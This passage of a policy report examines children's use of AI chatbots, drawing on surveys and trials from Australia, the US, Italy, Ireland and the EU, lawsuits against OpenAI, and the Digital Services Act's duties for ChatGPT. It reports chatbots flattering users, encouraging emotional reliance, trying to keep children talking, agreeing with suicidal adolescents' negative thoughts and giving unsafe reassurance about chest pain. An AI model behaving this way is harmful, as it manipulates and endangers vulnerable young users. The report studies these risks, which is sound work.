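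The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports mixed results from a third randomised study, which lasted several weeks. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and reliance on the chatbot, while some other patterns of use brought short-term relief. Participants chose how heavily to use the chatbot, so the finding about heavy users is a correlation even though the study was randomised.

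A trial with adolescents would be harder, because researchers would need parents' consent and schools increasingly expect pupils to use AI. But a two-week break from chatbots during the summer holidays seems feasible and would reveal more than another survey.

### Signs of dependence

Among American children who use AI, 20% (about 17% of all the children surveyed) said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without it for a month. Among daily users, 42% said so, but only 11% chose "very hard".

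Difficulty going a month without AI is a weak sign of dependence in the medical sense, since a child might also find a month without a calculator hard. Common Sense Media also counted search summaries as AI, and those would be difficult to avoid for a month even if a child wanted to. A more worrying finding is that 16% of children who use AI for homework said they have difficulty starting or finishing it without AI, as did 28% of those who use it for homework every day.

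Common Sense Media combined these two questions with a third, on whether AI sometimes seems to understand the child better than most people do. By its count, 29% of AI users and 52% of daily users showed dependence on at least one of the three. Only 4% did so on all three. The 29% includes both children who rely on AI for essays and children who rely on it emotionally, which are different problems. Emotional reliance was more common among children who find it hard to make friends. Of these children, 22% felt that AI sometimes understood them better than most people, compared with 8% of those who make friends easily.

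Some teenagers describe something closer to addiction. Nagata and colleagues cite interview studies in which adolescents and young adults reported losing sleep, feeling distressed when they stopped using chatbots, and trying and failing to cut down. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorted Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and AI companions into 53 topics, and found accounts of chatbots replacing friends and disrupting schoolwork. Such accounts show that some young people have these problems, but they can't show how many, because a teenager with no complaints about a chatbot has little reason to post about it.

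### Warmth and flattery

The way a chatbot talks may matter more than how long a child spends with it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations about classmates ignoring a pupil's ideas. The chatbot gave much the same advice in both. In one, it said that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings.

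The adolescents preferred the warm version more often than the plain one. On a 1-to-5 scale, they rated it higher for emotional closeness (3.6, against 2.8) and for seeming human (4.0, against 3.3). Those who preferred it had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plain version or liked both. Parents were more likely than their children to choose the plain version.

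The children who most need company may also be the most drawn to a chatbot that offers it. This fits the idea that lonely children seek out AI, and it suggests that a developer can make its chatbot more or less attractive to them by changing a few phrases. But the adolescents only read two short transcripts, so Kim and colleagues did not measure the effects of months of warm replies. The families were also unusually keen on technology, since 58% of the children had already used a companion app.

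Sycophancy can cause harm more directly. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which replies are better, and people tend to like replies that take their side. According to Nagata and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people in experiments more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to accept responsibility for it.

The experiments measured attitudes right after one conversation, and the review doesn't present them as research on adolescents. Still, flattery could matter to a 14-year-old. A boy who has insulted his best friend may never apologise if his chatbot assures him that he was only being honest. Whether flattery ends children's friendships over a school year is still unknown, and I think that is the question most worth testing.

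### Good feelings and possible benefits

The eSafety Commissioner found that 85% of the Australian children who had used an AI assistant or companion said it had made them feel positive in some way, such as happy, smart or reassured, while 47% said it had caused a negative feeling, such as worry, confusion or hopelessness. These groups were about 67% and 37% of all the children surveyed.

At least three in ten users must have had both positive and negative feelings. Comparing the two figures can't show whether AI is good for children, because they measure only whether children ever had these feelings, not how often or how strongly. Children with a disability were more likely than others to have had a negative feeling, but that could mean anything from irritation at a wrong answer to distress.

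Evidence of lasting benefit is about as weak as evidence of lasting harm. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher wellbeing, most clearly if they were very lonely. This is also a correlation, and the Character.AI study found one in the opposite direction. Nagata and colleagues review research on young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less depressed, anxious and lonely.

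The purpose of use therefore seems to matter, but it is hard to separate from the user's state of mind, since people who are coping well may be freer to use chatbots for things like schoolwork. The most concrete benefit recorded for children is modest. Of the American children who felt lonely and had discussed their feelings with AI, 48% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, but nobody has checked how many then received it.

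### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The most serious claims about ChatGPT and young people come from lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. It responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

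These are allegations, and the private suits concern particular people. But courts can examine evidence that surveys can't capture, including months of one person's conversations, what the company knew and what its safeguards did. Kim and colleagues note that in widely reported cases of adolescents who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, the transcripts contain intimate and highly affirming language, sometimes including agreement with the young person's negative thoughts.

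Even a full transcript may not show what would have happened without the chatbot, since some of these adolescents may already have been very unwell. Research on delusions, which consists largely of case reports, theory and one-off surveys, faces the same difficulty. In one survey of 1,003 young adults, those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. This could mean that AI contributes to delusions or that people prone to them are drawn to it. Nagata and colleagues think AI may shape or amplify psychotic experiences but are reluctant to call it a direct cause.

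Lawsuits also cannot show how common such harm is. Two-thirds of American children have used a chatbot, so many children who come to harm for any reason will have used one. The states' cases may not depend on how common harm is, because a company can mislead parents about safety even if most children come to no harm.

But the surveys and trials can't rule out rare, severe harm either. If chatbots seriously harmed one child user in 10,000, a survey of 1,204 children would probably not include a single case, and the average loneliness score would not change. At that rate, chatbots would seriously harm 2,000 of the 20 million child users that UNICEF counted in ten countries.

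## What is known about children in the European Union

None of the three main surveys included an EU member state. eSafety's survey covered Australia, Common Sense Media's covered the United States, and UNICEF's covered ten other countries.

The largest survey European researchers have run on children's use of AI found that 72% of those aged 9 to 16 had used generative AI in the past month, and 15% had talked to it about their worries. Both figures varied widely between countries. In Ireland, 3% of children had talked to AI about their worries, compared with 24% in Italy.

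### Seventeen countries, one average

EU Kids Online (2026), a network of university researchers, surveyed 25,592 children in 17 countries between April and November 2025. The researchers designed the questionnaire for schools, an advantage over the Australian and American surveys because schools can reach children whose parents would never join a survey panel. But some head teachers were reluctant to let researchers question the youngest pupils, and Belgium and Finland couldn't cover the whole age range.

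The children first read an explanation of generative AI that named ChatGPT, Gemini and two image generators. They then ticked what they had used it for in the past month. The 72% therefore covers image generators as well as chatbots, but it includes only children who had used AI in the past month, which is a stricter test than whether they had "ever" used it.

Three of the 17 countries (Norway, Serbia and Switzerland) are outside the EU. Leaving them out raises the average to about 74%. A bigger problem is that the survey did not include France or Germany, where about a third of the EU's population lives. Every country except Malta also has equal weight in the average, so Luxembourg affects it as much as Italy does.

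The highest national figure, 100% in the Czech Republic, is almost certainly wrong. It counts every child as a user, even those aged 9 and 10. *Generative artificial intelligence through the eyes of Czech children and adolescents* (Jaron Bedrosova, Dvorak and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the Czech children ticked "something else" in a list of uses that, as printed, has no option for children who had not used AI. Some non-users may have ticked that answer, and others may have skipped the question and so been left out of the calculation. Without the Czech figure, the average for the EU countries falls to about 72%.

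The table shows seven of the other EU countries. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| | Used generative AI in the past month | Talked to it about worries | Share of users who talked about worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 94% | 14% | about 15% |
| Italy | 89% | 24% | about 27% |
| Portugal | 85% | 23% | about 27% |
| Poland | 78% | 16% | about 21% |
| Finland | 62% | 8% | about 13% |
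| Spain | 47% | 9% | about 19% |
| Ireland | 40% | 3% | about 8% |
| All 17 countries | 72% | 15% | about 21% |

Nearly every Austrian child surveyed had used AI, but Austrian users were only about half as likely as Italian users to have talked to it about their worries. Something other than AI use must differ between the countries, but the survey data don't identify it.

Schoolwork was the most common use of AI in each of the 17 countries. Overall, 35% of children had used AI to summarise or explain a text, and 33% to write essays or stories for school. A quarter had asked for recommendations on what to do, watch or buy, 15% had asked about their health or fitness, and 4% had made a deepfake, a fake image or video of a real person.

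AI use rose with age, from 45% of children aged 9 and 10 to 86% of those aged 15 and 16. Countries differed most among the youngest children. In Ireland, 9% of 9- and 10-year-olds had used AI in the past month, compared with 70% in Italy. At 15 and 16, the figures were 65% and 98%.

The London School of Economics' announcement of these findings, *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026), also points to an emerging "AI divide" between richer and poorer children. This divide is small so far in the survey's figures. Of the children who rated their families as better off, 75% had used AI, compared with 70% of those who rated them as worse off.

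In its full comparative study, published later in the year, EU Kids Online (2026) found that around two-thirds of children "regularly" use AI tools. That doesn't mean use has fallen, because "regularly" is a stricter measure than once in the past month. The study covers 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Hate speech, loss of control over AI and privacy*, the newly added countries are Latvia and Romania, so France and Germany are still missing. Half of the children said their parents talk to them about what they do online, down from 66% in 2020.

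### Why European teenagers confide in chatbots

EU Kids Online also interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries, including 15 teenagers in Germany. All 244 had used generative AI at least occasionally, so the interviews can't show how common anything is among teenagers generally, but they do help explain the 15% figure.

Teenagers who asked a chatbot for advice about friends or romance often did so because they thought it was private. An Italian girl called Sara tells it the names of the people involved because, she explained, "it can't throw it back in your face". A 16-year-old in Poland found it easier to tell things to something that isn't alive. They were thinking of classmates who gossip, but confiding in a chatbot doesn't protect them from the company that runs it.

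Others wanted a second opinion on a quarrel, or someone to talk to at night. Nicola, a 15-year-old Italian boy, asked ChatGPT to keep him company when he couldn't sleep. He would still trust a doctor more on medical questions. Kathy, a 17-year-old in Malta, had pains in her chest and asked a chatbot to reassure her. By her account, it told her she was going to be fine, which was a poor way to deal with chest pain.

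### How fast Ireland is changing

CyberSafeKids, an Irish online safety charity, surveys children every year. In its 2025 survey of more than 9,000 children, 26% of those aged 8 to 12 and 36% of those aged 12 to 15 had used chatbots. A year earlier the figures were 5% and 12%, according to The Irish Times' *Children increasingly interacting with chatbots, survey finds*.

The 2026 edition surveyed more than 7,000 children. The Irish Examiner's *New rules have failed to lower amount of harmful online content* reports that 55% of them use AI, including 76% of those aged 12 to 15. Some of the increase may be because the question was about "AI" instead of chatbots.

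In 2025, 8% of the younger group and 10% of the older group used chatbots to chat and get advice, according to Cork Independent's *More than 9,000 children surveyed in new report about AI use*. In 2026, both figures had doubled, to 16% and 20%. The two reports describe this use in almost the same words, so a difference in wording is less likely to explain the growth. About one child in ten said AI was easier to chat with than people they know.

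The charity campaigns for tighter regulation, and its sample, though large, may not be representative. But if personal use is growing at close to this rate, the EU Kids Online figures from 2025 are already too low for Ireland, and quite possibly for other countries.

### The Italian 42%

UNICEF Innocenti found that 11% of child users ask AI for advice about their worries. It contrasts this with an Italian finding, from Save the Children's *About 42% of teenagers turn to AI when they feel sad* (2025), that over 40% of teenagers ask AI for help when they are sad, anxious or making important decisions. The Italian figure is much higher partly because the two surveys were very different.

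The research company CSA questioned 800 people aged 15 to 19 online over four days in August 2025, using quotas to make the sample resemble the country. Two-fifths of them were adults, aged 18 or 19. According to the slides in Save the Children's *XVI Atlante dell'infanzia* (2025), respondents rated how far they agreed that they had sometimes asked ChatGPT or another AI tool for help when feeling lonely, sad or anxious. Of the whole sample, 16% agreed strongly and 25% agreed somewhat, which makes the 42% after rounding. A further 21% agreed "a little". Including them would bring the total to 63%, but it is hard to know what agreeing a little with a statement of fact means.

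About 43% agreed with a separate statement about important decisions. The two groups presumably overlap, but neither figure is the share of people who did both.

The slides don't break down the 42% by age. On a similar question, about 55% of the AI users aged 15 to 17 had asked AI for advice on something serious and important in their lives, compared with 63% of those aged 18 and 19. The adults in the sample therefore probably raise the 42% a little. EU Kids Online's Italian figure of 24% is lower, as you would expect, because it covers younger children and a single month. Together, the two surveys make it likely that Italian teenagers confide in AI more than most.

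Among AI users, 21% said they had often found it more satisfying to discuss something with AI than with a real person, and another 43% said they sometimes had. But the question gave a teacher as one example of a real person, so these figures may include children who preferred a chatbot's explanation of schoolwork to a teacher's.

Save the Children also found no correlation between AI use and the teenagers' state of mind, whereas in the United States the heaviest users were the loneliest. The Italian researchers asked the teenagers how well statements such as "I often get bored" and "I find it easy to relax" described them. This is a crude way to detect distress, so the result is weak evidence that Italy differs from the United States.

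### Which foreign findings carry over

Patterns found outside the EU are more likely to hold there than exact percentages. Children in Europe, Australia and the United States use AI mainly for schoolwork and information, older children use it more, and a minority bring it their personal problems. The size of that minority is also similar on average. About 21% of European users had talked to AI about their worries in the past month, while 22% of Australian users had ever chatted with it about feelings or challenges.

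Teenagers in the EU also use largely the same products as those in Australia. ChatGPT was by far the most used tool among the teenagers EU Kids Online interviewed. In Italy, 9% of those aged 15 to 19 had used companion apps such as Character.AI, compared with 10% of Australian teenagers. The Australian finding that most personal use happens on mainstream assistants therefore probably applies in the EU.

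The level of use in one country can't be assumed to hold in another. Children in Ireland speak English and use the same apps as children in Australia, but in 2025 Ireland had the lowest figure of all the countries in the EU Kids Online survey, about half the Australian level. CyberSafeKids' newer Irish figure of 76% for children aged 12 to 15 is much closer to the Australian one, so children in Ireland may have started later.

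Differences in method can also be larger than differences between countries. Both UNICEF and EU Kids Online surveyed Serbia. UNICEF found that no more than 50% of children in any country it surveyed had ever used AI, while EU Kids Online found that 88% of Serbian children had used it in the past month, a gap of at least 38 points. The EU Kids Online survey came later, when more children were using AI, and its list of eight purposes may have helped children remember using it.

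Findings about particular groups are less certain. Jaron Bedrosova and colleagues found that Czech girls were more likely than boys to talk to AI about their worries, but eSafety found little difference between the sexes. In Australia, sexually diverse teenagers confide in AI more than others do. The European surveys described here do not show whether this is also true in Europe, though a wish for privacy could easily produce the same pattern there, perhaps more strongly where being openly gay is harder.

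Children who use AI seem at least as likely to share personal information in Italy as in Australia. Of the Italian users, 48% had shared real-life details such as names, addresses or confidential information, compared with 37% of the younger Australian users, who answered a similar question.

Rates of harmful replies are the riskiest findings to apply to other settings, because they depend on the product's safeguards and the language of the conversation. Teenagers told EU Kids Online that chatbots make more mistakes in languages such as Estonian, and many switch to English for better answers. A 14-year-old Czech boy mostly uses Czech because his English isn't good enough. If safeguards are also weaker in smaller languages, younger children would be the most exposed, because they are the least able to switch. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests can't show whether safeguards are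 weaker in those languages, because its invented children lived in the United States and Ireland.

Age rules also differ. Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts, and eSafety ran its survey two months later. The ban may have led some children to turn to chatbots for company, and may have cut others off from the chatbot built into Snapchat. The EU had no equivalent ban when EU Kids Online did its fieldwork.

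### The figures nobody has published

OpenAI doesn't break its EU user figure down by age, and the surveys allow only a very rough estimate of how many of its users are children. The EU has around 35 million children aged 9 to 16. If 72% of them use generative AI each month, that is about 25 million, and the interviews suggest that most have at least tried ChatGPT. But the 25 million includes users of image generators and rival chatbots, while OpenAI's figure covers only people who use ChatGPT's search. ChatGPT probably has millions of users under 18 in the EU, but the available data don't support a more exact estimate.

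OpenAI already identifies teenagers' accounts, so it must be able to count them. The count would miss children who pass as adults or don't sign in, but it would still be more informative than a guess based on surveys. The DSA may eventually let outside researchers obtain such data.

Official European surveys don't fill the gap either. In a European Commission (2026) survey of opinion in the general population, 39% of respondents named privacy as something that holds them back from using AI. The EU Children's Participation Platform's *Digital Fairness Survey Full Report 2026* (2026) reports the views of 4,786 children aged 12 to 17, from every member state, on apps, games, online shops and social media. These views come from a consultation rather than a representative survey, and 71% of the children were from Germany or Romania.

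Better Internet for Kids' *BEE SECURE Radar 2026* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents in Luxembourg see AI as a friend and 22% bring up topics with it that they wouldn't share with anyone else. These questions are directly relevant, but the respondents were aged 17 to 30, so nearly all were adults. The Joint Research Centre's EU-wide survey on chatbots and emotional support should be more useful. It covers ages 13 to 25, though, so it will provide findings on children only if the Centre reports the under-18s separately.

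## What the Digital Services Act requires of ChatGPT for minors

From January 2027, OpenAI must assess how ChatGPT may harm minors in the EU, reduce the risks it finds, and pay for an independent audit of that work every year. It must also give data to regulators and approved researchers. The DSA doesn't prescribe what ChatGPT should say to a child, but the European Commission can fine OpenAI for assessing or reducing the risks poorly.

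It is not settled how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission designated it as a search engine, but when a child confides in ChatGPT, it can answer without searching the web. On a narrow reading of the decision, the duties do not cover such conversations, and so leave out much of what worries parents.

### Assessing the risks

Article 34 of the DSA, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires OpenAI to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that come from ChatGPT's design, operation and use. The risks listed in the full text published by the Council of the European Union include effects on the rights of the child and the protection of minors, and "serious negative consequences" for anyone's physical and mental wellbeing.

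Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, OpenAI should consider how easily minors can understand the service, and whether its interface exploits their inexperience or may cause addictive behaviour. The exploitation can be unintentional, so OpenAI can't dismiss the risk by showing that nobody meant to make children addicted. An assessment should look into reports like those from Australia, where 8% of the children who had used chatbots said one had tried to keep them talking.

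OpenAI must weigh how severe a harm would be as well as how likely it is. The recitals suggest considering how many people it could affect and whether it could be reversed. Severity matters here because the surveys and trials of children's wellbeing can't rule out rare, severe harm. Suicide is irreversible, so OpenAI couldn't leave the risk out of its assessment just because the rate was low.

The assessment must also account for differences between languages. If ChatGPT refers distressed children to a helpline less reliably in Estonian than in English, tests in English alone would miss the problem.

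Where appropriate, OpenAI should consult the people most affected, for example through surveys or focus groups. It must later publish information about any consultations. That information should show whether OpenAI consulted children or only adults who speak for them.

OpenAI has to finish its first risk assessment by the date the duties start, repeat it at least once a year, and do a new one before releasing any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that this may be harder for AI companies than for older online services, because they change their models so often and have little guidance. In a campaign group's test, for example, GPT-5 suggested a way to continue the conversation far more often than the older model did. It is unclear whether a change like that counts as a new function, although it could easily affect how long a child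 stays in a conversation.

Risk assessments of other search engines are only a partial model for OpenAI's. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, quotes Google's 2025 assessment of its search engine. Google considered addictive use by minors, but gave its highest rating to the risk that children below the minimum age would get access and see harmful or unsuitable material. Unlike a list of links, a chatbot's reply can include a promise to always be there to listen to a lonely child. OpenAI will have to examine such replies as well, at least if the duties cover chat.

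### Reducing the risks

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks OpenAI has identified. It lists eleven kinds of measures a company might take, such as changing a service's design or testing its algorithms. One is specific to children and covers age verification, parental controls, and tools that help minors report abuse or get support.

None of the eleven measures is individually compulsory, because the article says that measures "may include" them. OpenAI already has parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so it could claim to have done much of what the list suggests. But the measures must be effective, and OpenAI would struggle to defend parent alerts as effective if they fail to arrive, as happened in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of newly linked accounts.

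OpenAI must also consider how its measures affect users' rights, including freedom of expression, and avoid restricting the service unnecessarily. For example, if it stopped ChatGPT from discussing any personal subject with under-18s, it would have to justify the effect on children who have nobody else to ask.

There is no official example to follow. The law requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish best practices every year, but its second report, from July 2026, describes what companies do without endorsing any of it. The report notes concerns about the effect of AI chatbots on minors' mental wellbeing but gives no specific measures for chatbots. The most relevant practice it describes comes from search engines, some of which respond to searches about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders by directing the user to family, friends and mental health professionals and showing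 material from authoritative sources.

### Independent audits

Under Article 37, OpenAI must pay an outside organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold OpenAI other services related to the same matters in the previous 12 months. OpenAI must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises.

The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend improvements, and OpenAI then has a month to set out what it will do. OpenAI may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

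An auditor judges whether OpenAI has met its legal duties, not whether children are safe. OpenAI could get a positive audit opinion for a careful risk assessment and sensible measures even if ChatGPT still gave some children bad advice. But a good auditor would test whether the measures work, rather than only confirm that they exist.

### Data for regulators and researchers

Article 40 gives the Commission and the Irish media regulator access to the data they need to check compliance. It also gives access to "vetted researchers", whom the Irish regulator must approve for a particular project. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect personal data. They must also publish their results free of charge.

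The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and children's safety on ChatGPT would qualify. OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must ask within 15 days and propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

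Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers can also get publicly accessible data without being vetted, but that would reveal little about children's conversations with ChatGPT, because they are private.

### Supervision and fines

The Commission can demand documents, inspect OpenAI's offices and require explanations of its algorithms, even before it opens a formal case. During a case, it can order temporary measures if users are at urgent risk of serious harm. It can also end a case by making OpenAI's own promises legally binding.

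Actual fines may be far below the maximum of 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches of the DSA.

The Commission issued its first decision against a company under the risk-assessment rules in May 2026. It found that the shopping site Temu had failed to assess diligently the risk of illegal products on its site and the resulting harm to consumers. The decision shows that a poor assessment can itself be a breach, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove that ChatGPT had injured a particular child.

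DSA investigations usually take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog, so a case opened in January 2027 might end in the second half of 2028 or early 2029. Verfassungsblog also pointed out that the Commission is both a political body and the enforcer, which exposes its decisions to pressure from the United States. The DSA was already disputed in trade talks before the designation, according to PYMNTS.

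Families can act without waiting for the Commission. Anyone can complain to the DSA regulator in their own country, and users can claim compensation under national law for damage caused by a breach.

### The rules for children that cover only platforms

Article 28, the DSA's most direct rule on children, requires "online platforms accessible to minors" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, but it doesn't apply to search engines. The Commission also wrote its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors for "providers of online platforms" (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The guidelines aren't binding even on platforms, but the Commission uses them as its benchmark for judging whether a platform complies with Article 28.

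*Article 28 DSA guidelines for public consultation* (2025), the Commission's draft of the guidelines, quotes the legal definition of an online platform as a service that, at a user's request, "stores and disseminates information to the public". ChatGPT stores what a child writes in a private conversation but doesn't publish it.

Calling ChatGPT a search engine therefore has several consequences for children:

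- **Safety.** A platform must ensure a high level of safety for minors from the outset. OpenAI has to act only on the systemic risks in its assessment, which leaves more room for argument about what it should have found.
- **Advertising.** Article 28 bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. That ban wouldn't stop OpenAI from ending its own policy of showing teenagers no ads. The company must still assess the risks of its advertising and publish a searchable archive of its ads. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission has already received questions about how ChatGPT's ads are targeted.
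- **Manipulation.** Article 25 bans platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate people. OpenAI has to consider manipulative design as a possible risk, but the outright ban doesn't cover a search engine.

Another DSA rule requires a service to explain its terms in language minors can understand, but only if it is aimed mainly at minors or used mostly by them. That is very unlikely to be true of ChatGPT.

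Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have had a drawback too, because the label could have helped OpenAI avoid liability. The law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users upload, and applying that protection to a chatbot would imply that its replies are someone else's content.

Parts of ChatGPT may nevertheless qualify as a platform. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) treats ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, partly because users can build and share their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. If the Commission agreed, Article 28 could cover the place where users share custom GPTs. But the definition of a platform excludes minor features that can't work without the main service, and OpenAI might argue that this exception applies to custom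 GPTs. Even if it lost that argument, a child's ordinary private chat would probably remain outside Article 28.

OpenAI could still follow the guidelines voluntarily. They include a yearly review of risks to children. PYMNTS reports that very large services can choose to combine this review with their Article 34 assessment.

### Does the designation cover a chat without a search?

On the narrow reading, the Commission designated only ChatGPT's search function. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, illustrates this with a local election. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the DSA should cover the answer, but it may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

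The user figures support this reading, because they count only people who used ChatGPT's search features. The DSA also defines a search engine by its ability to search websites, which ChatGPT doesn't do when it answers only from its training. Even Verfassungsblog's argument for the search-engine label depended partly on separating search from ChatGPT's other features.

Snapchat is a precedent for a designation that names a whole app but covers only part of it. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging.

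The broad reading starts from the Commission's description of ChatGPT. According to Hajdari, the Commission called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". The word "including" suggests that web search is only one way ChatGPT responds. Il Sole 24 Ore also points out that the designation refers to "ChatGPT", not to its search function.

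The wording of Article 34 better supports the broad reading. OpenAI must assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", which could include chat even if the Commission designated only search. The same model writes chat and search replies in the same window, and the software automatically determines whether a question needs a search, so a child may not notice any difference.

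The Commission has taken a similar approach to chatbots inside other services. According to Stieffatre, it indicated in October 2025 that the DSA could apply to large AI models if they were part of a service it had already designated. It would be odd for the DSA to cover a chatbot inside a social network but not the chat beside ChatGPT's search function.

The dispute is over the meaning of "related", which the DSA doesn't define. If it means connected to the search engine, chat clearly qualifies. But it could mean only systems that contribute to search, such as the software that ranks results. OpenAI could then leave out a conversation about feeling lonely, because it doesn't contribute to search.

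Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 would be useful even if chat isn't a related system. The model affects the quality of search replies, so an assessment of search must also cover how OpenAI designed and trained the model. That could reveal some of chat's problems, such as a tendency to flatter users, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to examine what happens over weeks of personal conversation.

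The broad reading seems better for risk assessment, because the law extends the duty to assess risks beyond the designated service. OpenAI or a court may disagree. MLex reports that members of the European Parliament from several parties have asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

### A 14-year-old who feels hopeless

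Suppose a 14-year-old girl in Kraków tells ChatGPT that nothing will get better and she can't see the point of anything, and ChatGPT replies without searching the web. OpenAI's obligations in conversations like this depend on which reading is right.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | OpenAI may leave such chats out | OpenAI must assess how ChatGPT responds to minors in distress |
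| Measures | The DSA requires none for such chats | OpenAI must reduce the risks it finds |
| Yearly audit | The auditor needn't examine them | The auditor must check OpenAI's assessment and measures |
| Data for researchers | OpenAI could argue that such chats are outside the law | Vetted researchers could request relevant data |
| Fines | Only for failures connected with search | Also for failing to assess or reduce the risks of chat |

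On the narrow reading, OpenAI's duties could begin halfway through her conversation. If she asks for a helpline and ChatGPT searches for one, OpenAI would be responsible under the DSA for the risks of that reply, but not for those of the earlier reply, which may have determined whether she asked for help. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often in sensitive conversations, though a search might have found her a better source of help.

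Other laws, including EU data protection law, would still apply to the chat. OpenAI also has duties under the EU's AI Act, but Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that they don't neatly match those in the DSA.

On the broad reading, OpenAI would have to find out how ChatGPT responds when minors say such things. Testing one message in English wouldn't be enough, because the girl writes in Polish, she may never use the word "suicide", and her mood may get worse over several weeks. OpenAI would also need to know how often it mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, because the protections for teenagers don't help a child who has the adult version.

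OpenAI would then have to choose measures and show that they work. It could make ChatGPT suggest a Polish helpline and a trusted adult, and stop it from ending every reply with a reason to keep chatting. OpenAI would also have to fix the failures to refer users to crisis support that the Youth AI Safety Institute found, or explain why that finding was wrong.

Alerting her parents is a harder choice. It might save her life if she is in danger, but if her parents are the reason she feels hopeless, it could make things worse and discourage her from confiding in anyone. The DSA requires OpenAI to consider her rights, including her right to privacy, but doesn't specify when an alert is justified.

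One bad reply to this girl wouldn't prove a breach on either reading, because the duties concern systemic risks, but it could be important evidence if many other children had received similar replies.

### What audits and data could add to the surveys

The surveys depend on what children notice, remember and are willing to admit, but OpenAI has records of what they typed and how ChatGPT replied. If the duties cover chat, these records could fill several gaps in the survey data.

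The number of children who use ChatGPT in the EU is the simplest to find out, because a researcher could request totals of teenagers' accounts by age and country.

Researchers could also measure how often teenagers talk about their feelings, using one definition for every country instead of each survey's own question. They could use software to sort the conversations and release only totals, so nobody outside OpenAI would have to read a child's messages.

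Data on harmful replies is also missing. With a sample of real conversations, a researcher could estimate how often ChatGPT gives children harmful advice and whether the rate is higher in languages with fewer speakers. The researcher could also check whether the child had asked for the advice.

An auditor could check the safeguards directly. The auditor could count the parent alerts OpenAI sent and the ones OpenAI should have sent, and could also find out what OpenAI did about the replies users reported, which campaigners couldn't tell from outside the company.

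Conversation records can't show whether ChatGPT makes children lonelier, because they don't show whether a boy stopped seeing his friends or whom he would have told without a chatbot. Researchers would need to combine the records with repeated surveys of children who agree to take part, or run an experiment. If OpenAI has compared versions of ChatGPT on randomly chosen groups of users, the results could be especially valuable, though the company might try to withhold them as trade secrets.

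### When the first results are due

As of early December 2026, the additional duties don't yet apply. Since the designation, OpenAI has published a higher count of ChatGPT's search users. A drop in users is unlikely to free it from the duties, because the Commission ends a designation only after a service has spent a full year below the threshold.

The dates below follow from the deadlines in the law, counted from January 2027. OpenAI could finish sooner.

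| Latest date | What OpenAI must do | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Complete the first risk assessment, then send it to the Commission and the Irish regulator | Not necessarily |
| About March 2027 | Publish a report on content moderation, with user numbers for each EU country | Yes |
| About January 2028 | Have the first yearly audit | Not necessarily |
| About April 2028 | Publish the risk assessment, the measures and the audit report | Yes, except confidential parts |

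The law lets a company withhold its assessment reports until three months after it receives the audit, so the public may have to wait more than a year to read an assessment that regulators receive in early 2027. The Board's summary describes a stricter rule, under which companies must publish their reports "without undue delay" once they are complete. If OpenAI follows that version, parents could read its first assessment in 2027.

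Researchers can apply for data once the duties start. If they are approved, OpenAI has a "reasonable period" to provide it, so there is no fixed date for when they will receive it. A study of children's conversations with ChatGPT is unlikely to appear before 2028, and a dispute over whether researchers can request those conversations could delay it further.

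## Age checks, parental controls and proposed age limits

OpenAI has to identify which ChatGPT users are minors before it can give them extra protection, and it often has to guess. Parental controls help only the families that set them up. Identifying a minor correctly doesn't guarantee protection either, because two campaign groups found the safeguards unreliable in late 2026.

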